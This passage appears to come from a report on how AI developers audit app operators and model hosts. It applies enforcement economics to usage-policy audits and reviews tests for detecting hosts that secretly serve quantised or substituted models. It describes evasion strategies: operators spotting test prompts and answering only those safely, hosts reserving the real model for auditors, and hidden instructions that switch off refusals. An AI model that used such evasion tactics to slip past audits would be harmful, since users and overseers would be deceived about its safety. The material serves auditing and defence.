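Their own method gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection, then adjusted the results for that chance. It uncovered $41.5 million, and its estimates had almost no average error but varied about twice as much as those from purely random audits. A developer probably couldn't match this, because the IRS starts with a tax return containing hundreds of facts for every taxpayer it might audit, while a developer may not even have a list of the apps that reach its model through routers and hosts.

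### Where the calculation fails

All these figures assume that the test questions resemble what users ask. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. A tester might write a complete, correctly spelled sentence about self-harm where a ten-year-old would write four misspelled words. If the app handles the two differently, a perfect score on the tester's wording is little evidence that the child is safe.

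Tests also overlap. If a tester makes 300 questions by writing 30 and rewording each of them ten ways, an app that handles one version well will probably handle the other versions well too. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even when ρ is 0.1, the 300 questions count as about 158 independent ones, and the chance of catching a 1% fault drops from 95% to roughly 80%. Miller found that accounting for the overlap tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions about each passage.

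Asking the same question more than once helps, because a model can answer it well one time and badly the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that the verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict from 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. With three answers per prompt, the figure fell to about 5%. But the tester shouldn't count three answers to one question as three independent tests.

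Some violations appear only in long conversations. The homework helper might refuse to write a child's essay at first, then give in after forty messages of pleading. If each test is a single question, p is zero for this fault, and the tester cannot catch it however many questions she asks. She would have to hold whole conversations, each counting as one test. Kaur similarly counts a hundred attempts as one trial when an expert adapts each attempt to the last reply.

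A million answers are too many for people to read, so the developer will probably have another AI model grade them, and that model will make mistakes too. If it misses one violation in five, the tester needs 373 questions to catch a 1% fault instead of 299. Wrongly failing good answers does more damage. If the grader fails just 2% of them, an app that never breaks the rules has a 37% chance of reaching the five-failure cutoff. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, how two models compared also depended on whether gibberish counted as a failure. GPT-OSS gave gibberish in 6.1% of its answers and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma more often failed to refuse when it should have.

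Finally, the operator may recognise the test. Suppose the homework helper mishandles 10% of children's risky questions. Normally, 29 tests would give a 95% chance of catching it. If the operator can spot nine out of ten test questions and makes sure they get perfect answers, only 1% of tests will reveal a violation, and the tester will need 299 for the same chance. If the operator spots every test question, no number of tests will catch the app. The developer can measure its test's power by building a faulty app and seeing how often the test flags it, but the result will be too optimistic for an operator who tries to hide violations.

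## Models of inspection, penalties and gaming

The homework helper's owner would need time and money to learn to spot a tester's questions, and also to protect every child who uses the app. Economists have modelled this kind of choice for decades, mostly for polluters, tax evaders and speeding drivers.

### When violating pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary decision. A person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from using his time and money some other way. Let Y be his income from the offence, f the penalty in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the function that turns money into satisfaction. His expected satisfaction is

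pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

For a risk-neutral operator, who cares only about the average result, the expected payoff from a violation is Y − pf, where Y is the gain from violating, p is the probability of detection and f is the penalty. The operator therefore complies when pf exceeds Y.

Suppose the homework helper's owner gains $10,000 a month by leaving out his safeguards, and a suspension would cost him $50,000. He complies if the monthly probability of detection is above 0.2. If the developer audits a third of its deployments each month with a test that catches 90% of violators, that probability is 0.3. The expected cost of suspension is then $15,000 a month, which is more than he gains by violating, so he keeps the safeguards.

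Suppose he learns to recognise half of the audits and behaves well during those. The probability of detection falls to 0.15 and the average cost of violating falls to $7,500, so he gains $2,500 a month by violating. To deter him again, the developer would have to audit about 45% of its deployments each month or raise the penalty above $66,667.

False alarms weaken deterrence too. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives less protection from punishment. If q is the probability that a compliant operator is penalised by mistake, an operator complies only when (p − q) × f exceeds his gain from violating. Suppose the developer's test still caught 90% of violators but also flagged 40% of compliant apps. With a third of deployments audited each month, q would be about 0.13. Compliance would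 then save the owner only about $8,300 a month in expected penalties, so he would violate even though the developer is as likely to catch him as before.

Becker's theory seems to imply that the developer could save money by auditing less and raising penalties, since a harsher penalty may cost nothing to impose. If the developer cut the probability of detection to 0.002 and raised the penalty to $5 million, the average cost of violating would still be $10,000, with a hundredth of the audits. Becker found that this would be the cheapest policy if offenders were neutral towards risk or disliked it. He thought real offenders probably liked risk, since studies of American felonies suggested that the chance of conviction deterred them more than the severity of the sentence.

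A developer couldn't carry out the cheap policy anyway, because few small operators have $5 million to lose. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on polluters, lists statutes, politics and the offender's wealth among the limits on penalties. A developer's main threat is to withdraw its model, so an operator that can move to a rival's model in a weekend has little to fear. Becker's framework doesn't allow for operators leaving. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021), a preliminary draft, notes that the standard theory assumes participation is mandatory, as it is for a factory under a pollution law.

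They also add rewards to the theory, and find that if everyone must participate, changing the probability of a sanction deters more than changing its size. Suppose an operator who follows the rules gets faster service worth $20,000. If the developer catches him breaking them, he loses that service and another $50,000 through suspension. Raising the probability of detection by a tenth raises his expected loss on the whole $70,000 by a tenth, while raising the penalty by a tenth increases only the $50,000 part.

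Another assumption, which *Certainty of Punishment* spells out, is that potential offenders know how likely and how large the penalties are. Operators mostly don't know this, as the developers' terms name the sanctions but not how often audits happen. An owner who has never heard of a suspension might think the chance of one is near zero, and audits he doesn't know about won't deter him. If the true chance is high, the developer can improve compliance just by publishing it.

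Raising the penalty can also make a determined violator harder to catch. Heyes modelled firms that invest in "uninspectability", for instance by adding clean, useless sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty one. An operator that builds a filter to work only for suspected testers is making a similar investment. Suppose an operator gains $20,000 a month from violating and could spend $8,000 to halve its 0.3 probability of detection. The larger the penalty, the more this spending reduces the operator's expected loss.

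| Penalty | Profit from violating openly | Profit from violating and evading audits |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| $60,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

The operator doesn't evade at the lower penalty, but at the higher one he still violates and also evades, so the developer catches him half as often. Heyes concluded that where firms can evade detection, inspectors should make fewer but more thorough visits. For a developer, this probably means spending less on repeating a familiar set of questions and more on tests that an operator would struggle to tell from ordinary use.

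### Why the worst penalty shouldn't come first

Stigler wrote that if a thief loses his hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal $5,000. He called for penalties that rise with the severity of the offence, so that a person who has decided to break one rule still has a reason not to commit a worse offence. Economists call this *marginal deterrence*.

Suppose the homework helper's owner could gain $12,000 a month by leaving out the notice that the tutor is an AI, because children stay longer when they think they are talking to a person. He could gain another $5,000 by switching off the self-harm filter. The developer has a 0.2 chance of catching him either way. The table compares his profit, after the expected penalty, when the developer suspends operators for any violation and when it penalizes the missing notice more lightly.

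| Penalties | Notice missing | Notice missing and filter off |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 for any violation | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| $20,000 for the notice, $50,000 for both | $8,000 | $7,000 |

Under the single harsh penalty, the operator switches off the filter because doing so adds nothing to what he might lose. Under the lighter penalty, he leaves it on, but more operators will leave out the notice. For example, an operator who could gain $7,000 by leaving it out would include it under the harsh penalty but not under the lighter one.

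Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied when to accept weaker deterrence of minor offences in order to deter serious ones. They assumed that the authorities monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish them differently. They concluded that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that the law should allow some very minor acts altogether. Their assumption fits an audit that checks the notice and the filter in one session. It fits less well when the developer can read the traffic, because its classifiers will detect a dangerous answer far more readily than a missing notice.

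Lighter penalties also encourage operators to report their own faults. In a theory by Livernois and McKenna that Heyes describes, a firm's pollution equipment sometimes comes unplugged, and the firm must decide whether to report it. If the fine for the fault is too high, no firm reports it and more equipment stays unplugged. Similarly, if an update broke the homework helper's filter on Friday and reporting it meant suspension, the owner might quietly repair it on Monday, leaving children without the filter over the weekend.

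### Watching past violators

American firms appeared to comply with environmental regulations most of the time, even though penalties seemed too rare and too small to explain it. In Connecticut, according to Heyes, regulators issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties, averaging $221, in only 21 cases.

Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. Suppose the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group according to their last inspection. When it finds a violation by a firm in the lenient group, it moves the firm to the strict group without fining it. It inspects firms in the strict group more often and imposes the largest penalty it can for a violation. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient one. Firms in the strict group therefore have two reasons to comply: to avoid the penalty and to return to the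 lenient group.

A developer could do the same with operators. Suppose each operator gains $10,000 a month from violating, the largest penalty is $25,000, and audits always detect violations. The developer audits a tenth of the lenient group and three-tenths of the strict group each month. An operator in the strict group expects to lose $7,500 in penalties by violating, which is less than the $10,000 he gains. But if he doesn't discount future income, returning to the lenient group is worth another $25,000 to him (the monthly gain divided by 0.4, the sum of the two audit probabilities). Being caught therefore costs him $50,000, and the expected cost of violating is 0.3 × $50,000, or $15,000, so he complies.

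In the long run, a quarter of operators would be in the strict group, and the developer would audit 15% of all deployments each month. If it spread those audits evenly, nobody would comply. With the two groups, a quarter of operators would comply at any time, and no operator would ever pay the penalty.

But the other three-quarters are violating. Harrington's regulator was trying to raise average compliance, which may be reasonable for smoke but is a poor goal for a children's app. The developer could treat missing notices leniently and reserve immediate suspension for serious harm. Heyes also describes Greenberg's version, which has a third group that repeat offenders never leave. Permanent termination would work similarly.

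*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the theory's result doesn't necessarily hold unless all firms are identical and the regulator knows their compliance costs. Operators range from students to banks, and a developer can only guess at most of their costs. In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two such groups, and their compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts. A simple model of people who don't calculate perfectly could explain the difference.

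The original puzzle may also be smaller than it looked, because regulators usually count a firm as compliant until they show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 government report which estimated that only 3% of the pollution sources listed as fully compliant with air limits actually were. A developer that counted every unaudited app as compliant would make the same mistake.

A developer can also bargain with an operator that has several deployments by overlooking violations at one in return for compliance at another. Heyes and Rickman, as Heyes recounts, considered a firm that must spend 15 to comply at each of two sites and faces a penalty of at most 10 at each. It complies at neither. If the regulator agrees to overlook one site in return for compliance at the other, the firm will spend 15 to avoid penalties of 20. A developer could get one safe app out of two this way instead of none. But it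 would knowingly leave the second app's users unprotected, and firms that could comply cheaply at both sites would do less than before.

### Persuasion, exclusion and empty threats

In the models so far, the owner is purely calculating and has no conscience. Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that this is often wrong. Braithwaite had watched inspectors at work in nursing homes and interviewed managers in mining and pharmaceuticals. He found people who took costly measures because the law required it or because they thought their residents deserved it, even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. He also found people who would exploit any inspector who trusted them.

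Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended starting with persuasion and escalating only if it fails. In their example, a workplace regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspending the firm's licence and finally revoking it permanently. They called this an *enforcement pyramid* because most cases should end at the bottom. The regulator should also forgive a firm that starts complying again. Persuasion is cheap, they argued, and treating well-meaning people as crooks makes them resentful and less willing to police themselves. They quoted an American wartime official's rough estimate that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if they saw a credible threat to the 5%.

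A developer has less opportunity for persuasion than an inspector who meets staff. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, friendly inspectors got tip-offs from staff who wanted head office to pay for repairs. An automated test of 5,000 apps gives a worried employee no one to talk to. A reporting address for operators' staff might bring in a few such tip-offs, although someone would have to read the messages.

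The pyramid is most useful where a developer would otherwise have only one drastic penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air, which it can hardly ever do, as the station knows. A developer faces a similar problem with a large intermediary, because suspending it would cost the developer revenue and cut off thousands of innocent customers.

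Suppose such an operator believes that the developer would carry out a suspension only one time in ten. As before, the operator gains $10,000 by violating, a suspension would cost it $50,000, and the developer has a 0.3 chance of catching it. The expected cost of violating drops from $15,000 to $1,500, well below the gain. Slower service that cost the operator $40,000 would deter it far better if the developer imposed it every time it caught a violation, because the expected cost would be $12,000. The sums would be larger for a very large operator, but the developer would still need a penalty that it was willing to impose.

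Small operators can escape a suspension by coming back under a new name. If opening a new account and moving the app costs $3,000, then the effective penalty for suspension is $3,000, however much the operator would otherwise have lost with the old account. If the chance of detection is 0.3, returning would have to cost more than $33,333 to deter an operator who gains $10,000 a month. The loss of a single account would presumably not have deterred whoever used more than 4,000 accounts against OpenAI in July 2026.

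Heyes cites research by Ringleb and Wiggins on a related trick among polluters, in which large companies put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets so that a court can't reach the parent's money. A violator that returns under a new name also defeats Harrington's scheme, because it starts in the lenient group. The developer could start every new account in the strict group, require a refundable deposit, or check who is paying. All three would burden honest newcomers, and a $34,000 deposit would keep out many of the small companies the developer wants as customers.

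### When the measured task crowds out the rest

An operator can also respond to an audit by concentrating on what it measures and neglecting the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can't measure them equally well. One of their examples was paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill the skills on the exam.

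With two tasks, the worker's pay is

β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Here β is a fixed wage, x₁ and x₂ are imperfect measures of his work on each task, and α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which the employer rewards them. Let t₁ and t₂ be the hours he spends. The best contract makes the following sum as large as possible, given that the worker will choose his hours to suit himself:

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

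B is the benefit to the employer and C is the cost to the worker, which depends only on his total hours. The last term is the cost of making a cautious worker's pay depend on luck. It grows with his dislike of risk, r, and with the variances, σ₁² and σ₂², of the errors in the two measures. The errors are independent in this version.

If the second task is very hard to measure, σ₂² is very large, so the employer has to keep α₂ near zero. But then a large α₁ leads the worker to put his hours into the first task, since an hour of work is equally burdensome on either task. The employer should therefore weaken the reward for the task it can measure well. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for performance.

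Suppose the homework helper's owner spends 40 hours a month on safety, 20 on answers to single risky questions and 20 on long conversations. The developer scores only the answers to single questions. If children need both, a simple measure of their protection is the square root of the product of the two numbers, which is 20. The developer then offers a reward for high scores, and the owner now works 50 hours, 45 of them on single questions. His score goes up, but the children's protection falls to 15. If he cared only about the reward, he would spend no time on long conversations, and the children's protection would be zero.

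Abandoning the reward may help a developer less than it would help an employer. A worker on a fixed wage has little reason to favour one task over another, but an operator earns its money from customers, so if the developer stops scoring safety, the owner may spend the 50 hours on advertising. The formula also assumes that pay rises steadily with the measured result, whereas suspension happens at a cutoff. An owner just below the cutoff has a strong reason to improve his score, and one far above it has almost none.

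Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed two other remedies that suit developers better. One is to assign easy-to-measure tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could supply its own safeguard for long conversations and leave the operator responsible for the rest. The other is to restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one. For example, the developer could limit the length of children's conversations until the operator shows that it handles long ones safely.

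### Announced, random and hidden audits

A developer that can test only part of its policy has to decide whether to tell operators which part. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared this choice to placing police on a road. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they either slow down everywhere or decide the risk is worth taking and speed everywhere. In an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) concluded that secrecy is better when police are plentiful or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding.

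Suppose the usage policy has ten rules and the developer can test two of them each month. An operator gains $10,000 from each rule he breaks, and a test always finds a violation. If the penalty is $30,000 per violation found and the developer keeps the choice of rules secret, the expected penalty for breaking each rule is $6,000, so the operator breaks all ten. If the developer announces the two rules, the operator follows those two. With a penalty of $60,000, the expected penalty under secrecy is $12,000, so the operator follows all ten. At that penalty, announcing the tests would be worse, because the operator would follow only the two announced rules.

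In general, keeping the tests secret works better than announcing them when the share of rules tested times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking a rule. Below that point, announcing the tests at least gets deployers to follow the rules that the developer will check.

This assumes that the announcement changes how the operator treats everyone. Telling drivers which road the police will watch makes that road safer for everyone on it, but telling an operator which accounts belong to testers protects only the testers. The developer can therefore announce that it will test self-harm answers in March, but should keep the questions, accounts and dates to itself. Announcing the date makes more sense for an inspection of records, where the operator needs time to find the documents and can't easily invent a year of them.

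Announcing who will be audited can also make a small audit budget deter more violations. Suppose 5,000 operators would each gain $10,000 from violating and lose $50,000 if suspended, and the developer can run 500 audits a month, each with a 90% chance of catching a violator. If the audits are spread evenly, the expected penalty is $4,500 and nobody complies. If the developer announces that it will spend all 500 on a named group of 2,000, the expected penalty for that group rises to $11,250 and all 2,000 comply, but the other 3,000 learn that they will not be audited that month.

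The developer could rotate the groups, though an operator that can switch its safeguards on for a month will switch them off again afterwards. But Scholz, whom Heyes cites, argued that people are more likely to comply when those around them do, which could make occasional intense enforcement better than constant light enforcement. This requires operators to see one another complying. Factory managers in one town may know each other's habits, but an app maker seldom sees how its competitors handle a child's question about self-harm.

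Hiding the weights in a score raises a slightly different problem. Suppose the owner has 40 hours to divide between two safeguards, and each hour spent on a safeguard adds 2.5 points to its score out of 100. If the developer publishes weights of 70% and 30%, he puts all 40 hours into the first and scores 70 overall, whereas an even split would have scored 50. If the developer hides which safeguard has the larger weight, putting all the hours into one scores 70 or 30 with equal chances, while an even split always scores 50.

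Both choices give the owner the same average score, so his decision depends on his attitude to risk. A cautious owner splits his hours across the safeguards, which is what the developer wants. But if the pass mark is 60, splitting them guarantees failure, so he does better to gamble on one safeguard. Hidden weights therefore work best when operators dislike risk and balanced work is enough to pass. They also work better if the first few hours on each safeguard achieve the most, since an even split then has the higher average score. The weights must also stay hidden, but an operator with many deployments, or a group of operators who shared their scores, could work them out by comparing results.

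Keeping the standard itself secret is also unfair to honest operators. *Teaching to the test* describes Debra P. v. Turlington, an American case in which students challenged a test they had to pass to get a diploma. A study found a wide gap between what schools taught and what the test covered, and a federal court ordered the state to stop denying diplomas for at least four years. A small company that fails an audit on a rule it has never seen has a similar complaint. It can't prepare or easily appeal, and it may waste money on the wrong repair.

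The developer can address much of this complaint by publishing the rules and keeping the questions secret. It could also show a failed operator which questions it got wrong, then retire those questions. Continually writing replacements costs money, but without this feedback an honest operator may not know what to fix.

Hidden weights are harder to defend, since an operator can know every rule and still not know which failures matter most. Lazear's work suggests that the right amount of detail depends on the operator. He thought tests should be clearly defined for younger children and vaguer for advanced students, because people who find learning difficult may give up if they don't know what to study. By the same reasoning, a two-person start-up should get an exact checklist, while a large company with a safety team can face a broader test, though the large company might reasonably object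 that its competitor's test is easier.

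## Experiments on detecting hosts that serve a different model

The homework helper's owner could follow every rule and still give children wrong answers if the host he pays to run the model has swapped it for a cheaper one. He might never notice, because a weak model can still write fluently and even a strong one makes mistakes. The model's developer is better placed to find out, because it can compare the host's answers with those from the original model.

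Researchers evaluate tests for model substitution by running their own endpoints, some serving the promised model and others a substitute, and applying the same test to all of them. Because they know which model each endpoint serves, they can measure the test's false-alarm rate and power directly. Nobody can check a flag on a live host this way, since only the host knows which model it is running.

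The substitute is often a *quantised* copy of the promised model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the copy needs less memory and costs less to run. Its answers differ slightly from the original's, usually more at 4 bits per weight than at 8.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A developer can't just ask both services the same question and check that the answers match, because models choose each token partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness there is, but turning it off doesn't solve the problem. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with two small models and 100 questions, and the hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

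Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers instead. They took 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and had each model continue them, about ten times per snippet. This gave 250 short answers from the reference model and 250 from the suspect. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the two sets is

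D = M(reference, reference) + M(suspect, suspect) − 2 × M(reference, suspect)

where M is the average number of matches between an answer from the first set and an answer from the second. If two reference answers share 8 tokens on average, two of the suspect's share 9, and one of each share only 6, then D is 8 + 9 − 12, or 5. When both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be near zero. Luck will push it away from zero, so the researchers drew both sets from the honest model 1,000 times and flagged a suspect only if its D was larger than 95% of those results.

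The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It also detected models that had received a little extra training. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between two sizes of Llama 3.1.

Few real customers ask for the same paragraph ten times, so a dishonest host might guess that someone is auditing it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The auditor runs the reference model on its own computers to generate 100 more answers to the same prompt.

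The auditor then scores all 101 answers. For each token, it looks up the token's place in the reference model's list of likely next tokens (first, second, fortieth), takes the logarithm, and averages over the answer. A high score means that the text contains many unlikely choices. The host's answer gets a rank

r = (a + U × b) / 100

where a is the number of reference answers with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host is serving the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten ranks should be above 0.9. If thirty are, the host's answers contain unlikely choices too often. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the n ranks from smallest, r₁, to largest, rₙ, and calculates

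ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

The test flags the host if ω² is so large that an honest host would reach it less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues allowed this test and Gao's 100 answers each from the host, and varied the substitute model's share of those answers from 0% to 100%. Averaged over those shares, power against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.21 for Gao's. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or of a small Mistral model, with average power of 0.09 or less, hardly better than flagging hosts at random. Hidden instructions that switch off a model's refusals were much easier to detect, with average power of at least 0.85 for the rank test.

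### Why honest hosts fail strict tests

In these simulations, an honest host generated text with the same settings as the auditor. Real hosts often choose their own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, discourage repeated words or add system instructions, usually without documenting these choices. Different chips and software also do the arithmetic slightly differently.

A trivial difference in output can make a host fail an audit. When Zhu and colleagues audited the Mistral model on a service run by Hugging Face, Gao's test flagged the service every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

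Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared live hosts that advertised the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed these to quantisation and low-level software. A developer that treated every difference as cheating would accuse almost every host, including honest ones. A host that uses 8-bit weights to offer a lower price deceives its customers if it advertised full precision, but not if it disclosed the quantisation.

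The developer therefore has to decide which differences it will tolerate, and tell hosts, before it tests them. Gao and colleagues allowed for one such difference when they audited live hosts. People commonly run Meta's Llama weights at two levels of precision, so the researchers flagged a host only if its answers differed from those of both versions. This protects honest hosts but reduces the test's power.

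False alarms do more damage when the results are public, as on the scorecards that the Chinese developer Moonshot publishes for hosts of its models. *KBF* (2026) similarly notes that a false alarm can implicate an intermediary in someone else's fault. Its test, which checks numbers at the edge of what a model has memorised, detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of 16 honest controls. But with only 16 controls, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

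### Counting the odd answers

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) built an allowance for honest variation into the test. They reasoned that a host's settings affect all of its answers similarly, whereas a host that sometimes substitutes a different model produces a few answers that look wrong among many that look right.

The test first scores each answer by running the promised model over the host's text:

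z = Σ(s − h) / √Σv

Here s is a token's *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. h and v are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model's own writing would have at that point, and the sums run over all the tokens in the answer. An ordinary answer scores near 0, and an answer that scores above 3 is far less probable than the model's own writing usually is.

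Next, the auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings their total closest to zero. This corrects for most of the effect of the host's settings, including those other than temperature. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceeded at most 5% of the time, then used the highest of these counts. The limit was between 5 and 8 odd answers in 200.

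They tried the test on 26 live endpoints that they considered honest, which served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on every endpoint and below 0.01 on most. They then mixed in real answers from other models. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 0.69 chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

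The table gives the power for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests, when hosts used their default settings and wrote longer answers.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
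| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The three settings with low power all involved the previous release. It is the same size as the promised model, so a host would probably save little computing by substituting it, but a host that neglected to upgrade might serve it by accident. The last two rows involve the same old model, so whether the test catches a substitute can depend on how the service runs it.

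Mei and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the test, which left penalties on repeated words out of the list of honest configurations. It flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. These flags were false positives by definition, because that service is the reference deployment.

Under the same allowance for honest variation, their adapted versions of the two earlier tests had zero power against 10% substitution. The researchers work for TokenRhythm Technologies and were comparing rival methods with their own, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They also hadn't built the 26 endpoints they counted as honest, and judged them from documentation and a short check of whether the host obeyed the temperature setting, so some of the passes could be missed violations.

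The test also misses some things a developer might want to catch. The list of honest configurations includes compressed copies, and endpoints running 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit with short answers, so a developer that requires full precision would need a different test. One endpoint openly adds its own system instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The homework helper also adds instructions to every request, so the developer should run this kind of test on the host's endpoint and not on the app.

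### Hosts that try to pass

Cai and colleagues modelled four ways a host that expects audits might plan for them: using a quantised copy, substituting another model on only some requests, treating benchmark queries differently from ordinary ones, and withholding technical data that an auditor could use.

Several tests failed to detect a model that had only been quantised. In earlier research, software trained to recognise a model's writing style could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised copy. Asking the model to name itself doesn't reveal whether it is quantised either, and a host can override its answer with system instructions. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. On one test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

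Benchmarks are even less effective against a host that recognises their questions, because it can answer those with the real model and all other queries with a cheaper one.

Part-time substitution weakens Gao's test in particular. If a host uses the substitute for a share ε of its requests, the average difference between its answers and the reference model's shrinks to ε times its full size. D is the square of that difference, so it shrinks by a factor of ε². In the earlier example, D was 5 when the host always served the substitute. If the host substituted a fifth of the time, D would fall to 0.2, which is easy to mistake for chance variation. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into the original's answers, the test detected 20% substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

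Zhu and colleagues found that the test's power stayed below 20% on smaller models, even when every answer came from the quantised copy. Gao and colleagues had reported strong results against 8-bit copies. Zhu and colleagues' smaller samples may partly explain their poor results, but nobody has fully explained the disagreement, so a developer should probably plan on the lower figures.

API-TAIL detects part-time substitution better because it counts individual answers. A host that substitutes a tenth of the time will give about 20 substitute answers in 200, and fewer than half of those need to look odd for the test to detect it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's test asks for random digits or short random strings, which different models choose with different biases. Where those biases differed enough, the test detected 30% substitution with a power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. It could also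 estimate the share of substituted requests to within 4 percentage points when it had a sample from the substitute for comparison. But children rarely ask a tutor for random digits, so an alert host might notice the test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite research in which a weak model learned to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

### Ordinary queries and hardware attestation

The simplest way to audit a host that tries to detect audits is to send it queries that look like customers' queries. If it can't tell them apart, it can't reserve the real model for auditors. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sent each prompt once. Mei and colleagues also used WildChat, along with code and mathematics. Because hosts can read WildChat too, a developer would be wise to keep replacing the prompts it uses. Zhu and colleagues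 acknowledge that they didn't test their method against a host that knows exactly how it works. Ordinary-looking queries also don't help against a host that substitutes another model at random, since it isn't trying to recognise auditors.

An auditor can learn more if the host returns the probability that the model gave each token. Cai and colleagues considered this the strongest software-based method, able to reveal even quantisation, but still not accurate enough to be conclusive. It also depends on hosts providing the probabilities. Of the 11 services they listed in March 2025, four returned none, and the others could stop. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also notes that many methods need access that hosted services don't offer. A cooperative host could instead agree on a *seed*, a number that fixes the model's random choices.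 *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with Gao's and Zhu's tests, which can only check that answers have the right overall pattern.

Cai and colleagues thought *hardware attestation* was the most robust solution. The host runs the model inside a protected area of its processor and graphics chip, which the host's staff can't read or alter through software. As the system starts, it calculates hashes of its programs, which are short codes that change if any part of the original changes. A program inside the protected area does the same for the model's weights. The processor then signs a report, and anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones. The protected program also has its own encryption key, so customers can tell that they are connected to it and not to a cheaper machine.

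In their trial with a small Llama model on one H100 chip, attestation reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. With 64 requests, users also waited 16% longer for the first token. Purely mathematical proofs that a computation was correct would avoid the need to trust the chip, but they are far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove that a small image model had computed one prediction correctly.

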